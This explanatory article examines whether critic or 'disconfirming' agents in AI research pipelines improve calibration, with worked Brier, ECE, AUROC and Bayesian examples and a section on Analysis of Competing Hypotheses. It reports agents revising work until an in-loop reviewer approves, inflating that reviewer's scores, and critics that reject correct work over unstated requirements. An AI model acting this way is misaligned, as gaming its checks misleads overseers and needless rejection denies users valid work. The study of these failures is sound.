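# Do disconfirming agents make AI research better calibrated or only more confident?

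## What disconfirming agents do and how their effect is measured

A disconfirming agent is an AI agent instructed to find reasons why a system's own conclusion may be wrong. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly runs code or searches the web, reads the results and chooses its next step. Developers put disconfirming agents inside research pipelines, which are chains of agents that take a question through hypotheses, experiments or searches, analysis and a written conclusion. Depending on the system, developers call the disconfirming agent a critic, reviewer, falsifier or contrarian. Intelligence agencies gave human analysts much the same job decades ago, and researchers have since run experiments on whether it helps. It is still unclear, for both people and AI agents, whether the check makes confidence match accuracy more closely or only increases confidence.

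### Research pipelines and confirmation bias

Most pipelines share the outline of The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Agon* (2026), which presents a later system, calls it the template for most of what followed. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases. The system first proposes research ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs code for the experiments, taking notes after each one. Next, it drafts a paper from the notes and plots. The paper receives criticism only in the fourth phase, after the work is finished, when an Automated Reviewer writes five reviews, merges them, and returns scores, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and an accept or reject verdict.

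The case for criticising earlier, and with a separate agent, rests on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason documented it in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and letting them test other triples. They mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess at the rule instead of ones that might disprove it. *CogBias* (2026) reviews the human literature and lists the forms of the bias that later work separated, including reading ambiguous evidence favourably and recalling evidence selectively. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) draws the distinction that is useful for a pipeline, between bias in choosing which evidence to collect and bias in interpreting evidence already collected.

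AI agents can both choose tests poorly and neglect the evidence they gather. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents searching for the cause of a fault ran 6,596 experiments before committing to a diagnosis. Only 24.1% of the experiments they chose could separate the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% for random choice. The agents usually found discriminating evidence anyway, with a median of 16 experiments remaining, but barely used it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports the same neglect in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the reasoning traces and revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%. Those figures come from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, all well behind the current models,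 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) changed only the story around fixed numerical data, and the agents' conclusions moved toward what they already thought likely.

Newer models differ widely in confirmation bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measures this bias when the experimenter plants a hypothesis before the search begins. Two GPT-5.6 models scored 42 points or more and Qwen3-Next scored 34, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored slightly below zero. How much a pipeline needs a disconfirming agent therefore depends on the model it uses.

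An agent can also raise an objection without giving it weight. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent whose main finding was that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on synthetic data the agent had generated. In its discussion, the agent called it plausible that these data might be harder than real data, then dismissed the concern with three irrelevant arguments, even though an earlier version of its data had yielded 100% accuracy. The criticism was right but changed nothing, which is why it matters which agent receives an objection and how it must respond.

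### Where the critic sits in three systems of 2026

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley pipeline that starts from a dataset and a stated objective. AlphaLab configures its own prompts, explores the data, builds the code that will score its experiments, and then runs up to 50 experiments on a computing cluster. A Builder agent writes the scoring code, and a disconfirming agent called the Critic, which shares none of the Builder's context, audits it for data leakage (test answers in the training data), lookahead (using information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made) and errors in the metric. If the Critic finds critical faults, the code goes back to the Builder. Otherwise it goes to a Tester, which writes and runs automated tests.

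In a traffic-forecasting campaign, the Critic found two faults. In an edge case, the input window could include the period the model had to predict, and one error measure used a weekly cycle where the standard benchmark uses a daily one. The Builder fixed both, the Critic approved the code, and all 23 tests passed about 40 minutes after the phase began. Hogan and colleagues cap the number of rounds because a language model told to find problems will always report more. In their experience, the substantive problems are gone within five to ten rounds, and the remaining objections are mostly about style. An unsupported objection from such a critic is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong.

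AlphaLab's Critic looks for flaws in the evaluation method before there are any results. Once the experiments begin, no agent is assigned to challenge their conclusions. One agent writes up each result, and another compiles periodic reports. In an electricity-forecasting campaign, the reporting agent flagged some suspiciously low errors, which Hogan and colleagues attribute to probable data leakage, but the system did not exclude those results.

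ScientistTwo, built mainly at Google, has a critic at every stage except the reproduction of the baseline and the writing of the first draft (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). At each of the other stages, an agent produces a candidate, a critic returns accept, refine or reject, and a refining agent acts on the feedback until the critic accepts or the rounds run out. Many of these critics are disconfirming agents only in a loose sense. The one that judges a new method checks whether it beats the existing best, which a method can do through a bug or a lucky choice of data. A more direct search for flaws comes late, when a reviewer agent called ScholarPeer reads the draft, lists weaknesses and gives a score from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, a planning agent turns the objections into supplementary experiments, a coding agent runs them, and another agent revises the paper for the next round.

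Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, uses two outside models as critics at different stages. Before settling on a question, the research agent, which runs on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, sends its five best candidates, without its scores or ranking, to a critic running on another OpenAI model. The research agent then decides which of the critic's points to accept. Over five runs the critic raised 119 points, and the research agent adopted 89 of them in whole or in part. The study design changed in every run, though the choice of question never did. In a study of Swiss crops, for instance, the agent replaced a classified map with farmers' declarations as the reference data, because calibrating and validating on the same map would have hidden the map's errors.

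The reviewer receives the first draft and the full records of the study. It runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which comes from a different developer and model family than the research agent's model. It reruns the analysis, checks that the plans predate the results, and returns a verdict, six scores and numbered findings. The research agent then has two hours to respond. All five reruns reproduced the reported numbers, and most of the problems the reviewer found were in interpretation. One draft claimed that a new kind of satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands, although the agent's own control runs with shuffled data had produced changes just as large. The agent withdrew the claim after the review.

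The research agent adopted all 40 findings at least in part, and no one reviewed the final versions. The findings may all have been good, or the agent may defer to reviewers. Fujimura ran no comparison without the reviewer and notes that the rerun used the agent's own code rather than an independent implementation. The rerun would therefore have repeated any mistakes in that code.

### Four designs

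Underneath the different names there are four ways of going about disconfirmation, and a pipeline can combine them.

An agent can score rival hypotheses against the evidence. The human model for this is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an intelligence technique that scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Similarly, when an experiment fails, SAGE, the system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), generates several explanations and evaluates each one separately. It then returns to the hypothesis, the experimental design or the code, depending on which explanation holds up. Both methods can identify the right explanation only if it is among the candidates.

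Some disconfirming agents attack one conclusion at a time. *FALCA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions through long web searches. A Searcher proposes candidate answers, and an independent Falsifier looks for evidence against each. The Falsifier returns a verdict of reject, survive or uncertain, along with the requirements the candidate fails, those still unresolved, the evidence it retrieved and suggestions for further searches. The system then deletes the rejected candidates from the record the Searcher builds on. This is close to devil's advocacy, in which a group assigns someone to argue against the favoured view whatever that person believes.

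Debate uses several agents that answer one another instead of a single attacker. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) assigns agents the roles of innovator, pragmatist and contrarian. They criticise each other's hypotheses and later each other's interpretations of the results, and a synthesizer then merges their outputs into one document. A good objection therefore has to hold up in the debate and then be included by the synthesizer.

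In the remaining design, the agent runs a new test. ScientistTwo does this when it answers a reviewer with supplementary experiments. Fujimura's reviewer does a more limited version, repeating the original calculation to check the numbers. An experiment can produce evidence that nobody had when the conclusion was written, whereas argument can only reweigh existing evidence and a search can only find what someone has already recorded.

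### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

To judge whether disconfirming agents work, we need to separate several properties that people call "reliability". Accuracy is the share of conclusions that are right. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the rate at which the statements prove true. Of the conclusions a calibrated system holds at 80%, four in five are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true conclusions than to false ones. A system is overconfident when its stated probabilities are higher than its success rate.

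Calibration alone is a low bar. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out, a forecaster who always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody which conclusions to trust. Researchers therefore use several measures together. Write *c* for the stated probability of a conclusion and *y* for the outcome, 1 if the conclusion is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average squared error over *n* conclusions:

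$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the conclusions into *M* bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of conclusions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share true}_m-\text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

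AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one true and one false conclusion are drawn at random, the true one has the higher probability. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, counting a tie as half a win. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a pipeline reaches six conclusions, of which A, B and C are true and D, E and F are false. The table gives its confidence in each conclusion with no check and then with each of three invented critics. The booster adds 10 points to every conclusion, the blanket doubter subtracts 20 points from every conclusion, and the informed critic responds to actual errors.

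| | No check | Booster | Blanket doubter | Informed critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 80% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| B (true) | 80% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| C (true) | 60% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| D (false) | 80% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| E (false) | 60% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| F (false) | 60% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 80% | 50% | 53% |
| True among those above 50% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
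| ECE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

With no check, the pipeline is overconfident, because its confidence averages 70% but only half its conclusions are true. Two of the three conclusions at 80% are true, a gap of 13 points, and one of the three at 60% is true, a gap of 27 points. The average gap is 20 points, so the ECE is 0.20. The squared errors are 0.04 each for A and B, 0.16 for C, 0.64 for D and 0.36 each for E and F. They sum to 1.60, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.27. The three true and three false conclusions form nine true-false pairs. The true conclusion ranks higher in four pairs, lower in one and ties in four. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 6 out of 9, or 0.67.

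The booster and the blanket doubter both produce a uniform shift, a change that moves confidence equally for true and false conclusions and so adds no information about which are true. This shift leaves AUROC unchanged but changes ECE. The blanket doubter ends with a lower calibration error than the informed critic despite having examined nothing, so judging the agents by calibration alone would wrongly favor the blanket doubter.

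The Brier score gets the order right because it rewards both calibration and separating likely from unlikely cases. Lin and colleagues cite a decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who expressed the score as a calibration penalty minus a credit for separation, plus a constant that depends only on the overall success rate. In the example the constant is 0.25. The unchecked pipeline scores 0.044 − 0.028 + 0.25. The blanket doubter cuts the penalty to 0.004 and leaves the credit at 0.028. The informed critic's improvement comes from raising the credit to 0.167.

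Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the bins. If all six conclusions go in a single bin, the blanket doubter's error drops from 0.07 to zero. Lin and colleagues warn that the number and spacing of bins can change which of two methods looks better. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration, so a system could state 99% for its true conclusions and 98% for its false ones and earn a perfect score.

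Lu and colleagues compared their Automated Reviewer with the decisions of a machine-learning conference on papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. Its AUROC was 0.65, meaning that, given one accepted and one rejected paper, it preferred the accepted one about two times in three. Human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment at another conference also scored 0.65, but the errors fell in opposite directions. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. The equal AUROCs don't show that the Automated Reviewer was much more lenient toward weak work.

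Most pipelines do not produce the probabilities that these measures need. AlphaLab's Critic passes code or sends it back, and Fujimura's reviewer asks for a major or minor revision, but neither estimates how likely the conclusion is to be true. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol that requires an agent to record its belief in each hypothesis when proposing it and again after seeing the evidence. The planning-style agent in the same study, which had no such requirement, spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a belief. Measuring whether a critic improves calibration requires asking the system for probabilities before and after the critique.

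### Two answers, and the comparison with intelligence analysis

Disconfirming agents may make AI research better calibrated. A false conclusion usually has a fault in the data, code or inference, so an agent that searches for faults should find more of them in false conclusions than in true ones. If the system then lowers its confidence or withdraws the claim, the gap between its confidence in true and false conclusions widens, as it does under the informed critic in the table. In practice, AlphaLab's Critic found that a currency-forecasting feature used the current day's closing price, which would not be available at the time of the forecast. Fujimura's reviewer caught the wetland claim, which the agent had written up despite its own controls.

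The rival view is that disconfirming agents only make the pipeline more confident. A critic built on the same model as the authoring agent, or trained on similar data, may miss the same errors. Checkers also have their own biases. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) showed that one false note attributed to an authority could overturn up to 40% of a judging agent's correct verdicts, even though the agent had collected decisive evidence itself. An authoring agent that revises until the critic approves may be learning how to get approval. That approval may then raise the system's confidence in the conclusion and perhaps make readers less wary of it.

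Nam and colleagues scored ScientistTwo's papers on 49 problems with ScholarPeer, the reviewer inside the loop, and with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system never saw during development. Over two rounds of review and rebuttal, ScholarPeer's average score rose from 5.2 to 6.9 to 7.6, while the outside reviewer's average went from 5.6 to 5.8 to 5.7. Most of the apparent improvement therefore showed up only in the scores from the reviewer inside the loop. But the share of papers that the outside reviewer would accept rose from 49% to 73.5% in the first round before slipping to 69.4% in the second, so some of the first round's improvement did carry over. (A small change in the average can do this if many papers score near the cutoff.) Both reviewers are language models judging manuscripts, and neither score shows whether the papers' claims are true.

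Every measure in the previous section requires knowing whether each conclusion is correct, which nobody knows in advance for new research. Outsiders often cannot find out by reproducing the work either. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

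Intelligence analysts have long worked under the same handicap. An analyst judging whether a foreign government is hiding a weapons programme has only partial reports, some of them perhaps planted, and cannot run an experiment to settle the question. The answer may come years later or never, so analysts have little chance to learn from their mistakes which of their reasoning habits are sound. Their agencies adopted procedures such as ACH and devil's advocacy, hoping that a disciplined search for contrary evidence would make up for the missing feedback. These procedures predate language models, so researchers have had time to test them on people, using problems whose answers the experimenters knew.

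The parallel between AI reviewers and analysts is weakest where a pipeline can check its own work by computation, which analysts can seldom do. But recomputation did not expose the main faults in Fujimura's five drafts. The numbers all reproduced, but the reviewer disputed their interpretation: which estimate should lead the abstract, how much weight a control deserved, and whether the result had been predictable from the design. On such questions, an AI reviewer is in much the same position as an analyst.

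## How much confidence a passed check justifies

A critic's approval is only weak evidence that a conclusion is right if the critic approves wrong conclusions nearly as often as right ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount by which an approval should raise confidence in the conclusion.

### The likelihood ratio of a check

Write *R* for a right conclusion and *W* for a wrong one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each once the conclusion has passed the check:

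$$P(R\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\text{pass})},\qquad P(W\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(\text{pass})}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the overall pass rate:

$$\frac{P(R\mid\text{pass})}{P(W\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid R)}{P(\text{pass}\mid W)}$$

The odds of a conclusion are its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. A passed check multiplies these odds by the check's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a true conclusion passes divided by the chance that a false one does. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies this rule to AI verifiers and notes two special cases. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio below 1 means that false conclusions are more likely to pass than true ones, so the check becomes useful if someone reverses its verdicts.

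Suppose a pipeline reaches 100 conclusions, of which 40 are right. A weak checker passes 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, which is 36 of each, so a pass justifies 50% confidence. Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that a conclusion is right by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises them from 40/60 to 1. A strict checker also passes 90% of the right conclusions but only 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 42 conclusions, of which 36 are right, so a pass justifies 86% confidence. Both checkers pass right conclusions at the same rate, so testing them only on right conclusions would not reveal the difference.

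A failed check is also evidence. The weak checker rejects 4 right conclusions and 24 wrong ones, so a rejected conclusion has a 14% chance of being right. Averaging the 72 passed conclusions at 50% and the 28 rejected ones at 14% gives 40%, the same as before the check. A check therefore can't justify raising the average confidence of a pipeline that was already calibrated. If the pipeline raises its confidence after every pass without lowering it after failures, it ends up overconfident.

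Measured likelihood ratios vary widely. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in which language models that judge answers pass most right ones but catch few wrong ones. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, cites rates of 96% for passing right answers and under 25% for catching wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then below 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, so a pass raises confidence in a conclusion from 40% to 46% at most. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs that must accept every valid solution to a task and reject invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones, a ratio of about 12, which would raise confidence from 40% to 89%. Kimi K3's programs accepted slightly more valid solutions (70.2%) but rejected only 83.2% of invalid ones, so a pass from them would raise confidence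 from 40% to just 74%.

These ratios may not carry over to a research pipeline, because Yin and colleagues constructed the invalid solutions themselves, and a pipeline's own errors may be harder for its critic to see. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as solvers and checkers. They measured the gain from checking as the percentage of accepted answers that were right minus the percentage of all answers that were right. By that measure, the gain is 10 points for the weak checker above and 46 for the strict one. In their study, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, and checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. A likelihood ratio therefore applies to one pairing of checker and pipeline, and a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

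The value of a verdict also depends on how many of the conclusions were right to begin with. If 90 of the 100 conclusions were right, the weak checker would reject 9 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so most of its objections would be false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports this problem at MagicSchool, an education company that runs 21 AI evaluators on its product. Once real failures had become rare, false alarms outnumbered them even at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

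### Passing more than once

Suppose the 72 conclusions that passed the weak checker go through it again. If its second round of mistakes is independent of the first, it passes 90% of the 36 right conclusions and 60% of the 36 wrong ones. About 32 right and 22 wrong remain, so 60% are right. Each independent pass multiplies the odds that a conclusion is right by 1.5, so ten passes in total would justify 97% confidence.

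If the second check misses the same errors as the first and passes the same right conclusions, all 72 pass again and the share that are right stays at 50%. Anyone who assumes the checks are independent would report 60% confidence after the second pass and 97% after the tenth.

Most repeated checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the weak checker never catches 30 of the 60 wrong conclusions and passes each of the other 30 one time in five. Its average pass rate for wrong conclusions is still 60%. Further checks remove nearly all of the wrong conclusions it can catch, but the 30 it never catches remain. If the same 36 right conclusions pass every time, the share of passed conclusions that are right rises from 50% after the first check to at most 55%.

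Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. The wrong answers that pass one check are mostly those the checker has trouble detecting, so each later check faces a harder set. In one of Han's examples, half the answers are right at the start, every right answer passes, and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones on average. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, an answer that passed five of them would be 99.8% likely to be right. With the correlation, it is 95.3% likely to be right, so errors are about 20 times as common among the answers that pass.

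Extra checks can make the conclusions that pass less reliable, because they also reject right ones. If the second check passes all 36 surviving errors but rejects another tenth of the right conclusions, the share of passed conclusions that are right falls from 50% to 47%. In another of Han's examples, reliability peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty.

Han's figures come from formulas and simulated data, but strong correlations also occur in practice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 within single-model juries. Developers can measure the correlation for their own checker by collecting known errors from the pipeline and asking for two verdicts on each. In Han's simulation, this method estimated the correlation at 0.27 when the true value was 0.30. Finding the ceiling takes far more data, since even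 five verdicts per error could not distinguish errors the checker always passes from errors it passes 97% of the time.

Long runs of agreement can be a sign of bias. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled police line-ups. In a fair line-up, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is biased, and its witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees lowers it, because a long unanimous run is more likely to come from a biased line-up than from fallible witnesses at a fair one.

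Agreement among AI critics is weak evidence when they share a blind spot, just as agreement among witnesses is when the line-up is biased. In Agarwal's search for software flaws, ten reviewing agents all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security weakness, but a single empirical test showed that the weakness did not exist. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which presents a system for open mathematical problems, describes a critic that kept its memory of earlier rounds and accepted versions of an incomplete proof at seven iterations. Those acceptances were far from seven independent checks, and a fresh critic rejected every version.

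A pass also means less when the pipeline revises until the critic approves. Suppose the strict checker's verdicts vary independently from one submission to the next, and the pipeline submits each conclusion up to five times, changing the wording but not the error. Nearly all the right conclusions eventually pass, but so do 41% of the wrong ones (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). An eventual pass then justifies 62% confidence instead of 86%. A revision could also fix the error, but the pass alone doesn't show whether it did.

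### Uniform shifts and Platt scaling

A uniform shift like the blanket doubter's can greatly improve the Brier score without changing discrimination. Suppose 30 of 100 conclusions are true and the pipeline assigns each an 80% probability of being true. Its Brier score is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46. A critic that lowers every estimate to 60% reduces the score to 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30.

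If every conclusion is given the same confidence, the best possible score is 0.21, reached at 30%, the share of conclusions that are true. A lower score requires information about individual conclusions. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the weak and strict checkers to the same 100 conclusions and setting confidence by Bayes' rule after each verdict.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
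|---|---|---|
| 80% for every conclusion | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every conclusion | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 30% for every conclusion | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Weak checker: 39% after a pass, 10% after a failure | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Strict checker: 79% after a pass, 5% after a failure | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Lowering every estimate from 80% to 30% improves the Brier score by 0.25, and using the weak checker's verdicts then improves it by only another 0.02. So a large improvement after a developer adds a critic may have almost nothing to do with what the critic found. Lowering the estimates helps here only because this pipeline was overconfident. The same critic would have made an underconfident pipeline's calibration worse.

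Platt scaling can produce such a shift with no critic at all. It refits stated probabilities to known outcomes by converting each probability *p* to the logarithm of its odds, applying a straight line, and converting back:

$$\hat p=\sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A logistic regression on past conclusions whose truth is known estimates *a* and *b*. The constant *b* multiplies the odds of every conclusion by the same factor, *e*ᵇ, whereas an informative check multiplies them by one factor if the conclusion passes and another if it fails. The slope *a* stretches or compresses the differences between conclusions. In the example, *a* = 1 and *b* = −2.23 turn every 80% into 30%. If *a* is positive, the ranking stays the same, so AUROC cannot change.

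In experiments with language models, Platt scaling improved calibration with little or no gain in discrimination. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to the forecasts of seven models, fitting each subject area separately. For the four models without special training, calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11 and the Brier score by 0.08 to 0.10. No model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates how likely a model's answers are to be right, needed only 100 labelled examples for its Platt scaling. In subject areas absent from its training, scaling cut calibration error from 0.27 to 0.05 but did not restore the discrimination it had lost there.

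A model can therefore be well calibrated and still have almost no ability to spot errors. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the questions on one test correctly, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.509, barely better than chance.

A fair test of a critic should compare it with the same pipeline after recalibration. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a coding model whose bug-hunting prompt only shifted its confidence estimates by a uniform amount. Recalibration by Platt scaling needs known outcomes, which new research seldom has. A critic that merely lowers confidence may then be the only correction available, but without outcomes nobody can tell whether it lowers confidence by the right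 amount.

### Weighing objections

In the original example, a critic that finds fault with everything rejects all 40 right conclusions and all 60 wrong ones, so a rejected conclusion still has a 40% chance of being right. A critic that never finds fault passes all 100, and a passed conclusion also has a 40% chance of being right. Neither critic's verdict is informative, because each gives the same verdict to right and wrong conclusions.

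Some reviewers come close to the first extreme. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain a rejection and propose a fix, it rejected 87.9% of them, along with nearly all the buggy ones. Suppose reviewers with those error rates checked 100 research conclusions, 40 of them right. A conclusion rejected by the yes-or-no reviewer would have a 20% chance of being right. One rejected by the reviewer that had to explain and propose a fix would have a 37% chance, barely below the starting 40%. The second reviewer's rejections would therefore be weak evidence, but its rare approvals would be close to conclusive.

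GPT-4o is an old model, and the longer prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure much less, from 58.5% to 62.3%. But newer models can also write checks that reject every solution. In a separate batch of GPT-6 Astra's programs, Yin and colleagues found that about a third rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong, and that these programs caused over 90% of the wrongful rejections. One program failed all nine valid solutions to a banking task because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless look-up.

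The number of objections is a poor guide to how serious they are. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons behind 4,190 wrongful rejections and found that 48% were claims of faulty logic, often with no counterexample, while 14% relied on requirements that nobody had stated. An objection's weight depends on how much more often the critic raises it against wrong conclusions than against right ones. Suppose a conclusion has a 40% chance of being right. If the critic complains about sample size for 80% of wrong conclusions and 80% of right ones, the complaint leaves that chance at 40%. So does a list of ten complaints, if the whole list is equally common in both groups. If a rerun fails for 40% of wrong conclusions and only 2% of right ones, a single failure lowers the chance from 40% to 3%.

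A pipeline that accepts every objection can discard correct answers. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer that rejected a correct count of 17 circles because of a theorem that did not settle the question. The solving model then changed its answer to 7. Unanimous objections can also be wrong. Agarwal's agents all dismissed a candidate flaw in a colour-management library, but the flaw was later revived and added to the public register of software vulnerabilities.

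## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and its experimental record

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias in intelligence work. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that sets out the method, he calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

The method spread well before the experiments were done. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", a family of step-by-step methods that includes ACH. A 2009 US government handbook describes ACH as highly effective when there is a lot of data to absorb. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, point out that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

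### Heuer's eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, reproduce the version that trainers at a UK intelligence organisation taught:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the relevant evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working row by row, mark each item as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable for each hypothesis, and double the mark if the item is compelling.
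4. Delete the rows that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Add up the inconsistent marks in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest is tentatively the most likely.
6. Ask whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is and why the others lost.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

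The third and fifth steps are the core of the method. Working along a row makes the analyst ask whether an item that fits the favoured hypothesis also fits its rivals. Troops gathering near a border, for example, fit both a planned invasion and an exercise. In the fifth step, the analyst ignores consistent marks altogether. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For instance, one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But the claim that a particular country is building a bomb is not universal, and a single report will seldom refute it.

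### A worked matrix and the Bayesian answer

Suppose a power station shuts down and an analyst considers three explanations. In the table, C means consistent, I means inconsistent, and N means neutral or not applicable. A doubled letter marks a compelling piece of evidence. The number after each mark is the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. All the figures are invented, and an analyst using ACH would not write these probabilities down.

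| Evidence | Equipment fault | Employee sabotage | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vibration alarms sounded all week | CC (0.8) | N (0.2) | N (0.2) |
| 2. An engineer says the control screens froze first | I (0.3) | I (0.3) | C (0.9) |
| 3. A newspaper says the screens froze, quoting the same engineer | I (0.3) | I (0.3) | C (0.9) |
| 4. The control computers had no outside connection | N (0.5) | N (0.5) | II (0.05) |
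| 5. A dispute with a neighbouring state was under way | I (0.3) | I (0.3) | C (0.6) |
| **Inconsistency score** | **3** | **3** | **2** |

If each I counts as one point and each II as two, cyberattack has the lowest score, so ACH ranks it first, and the other two hypotheses tie.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of each item of evidence under that hypothesis:

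$$P(H_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)\;\propto\;P(H_i)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(e_j\mid H_i)$$

The sign ∝ means that the products still have to be divided by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying is valid only for items that are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. The newspaper report only repeats what the engineer said, so it is left out. Suppose that faults caused 80% of past shutdowns, and sabotage and cyberattacks 10% each. The product for a fault is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0288. Sabotage gets 0.0009 and cyberattack 0.00054. After division by the sum, a fault has a probability of 95%, sabotage 3%, and cyberattack, which ACH ranks first, only 2%.

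The next table shows how one answer changes into the other as pieces of information are restored one at a time. The first row converts the ACH score into probabilities by dividing a hypothesis's weight by three for each point. The percentages are rounded.

| Information used | Fault | Sabotage | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency points only | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Actual strength of items 2 to 5 | 26% | 26% | 47% |
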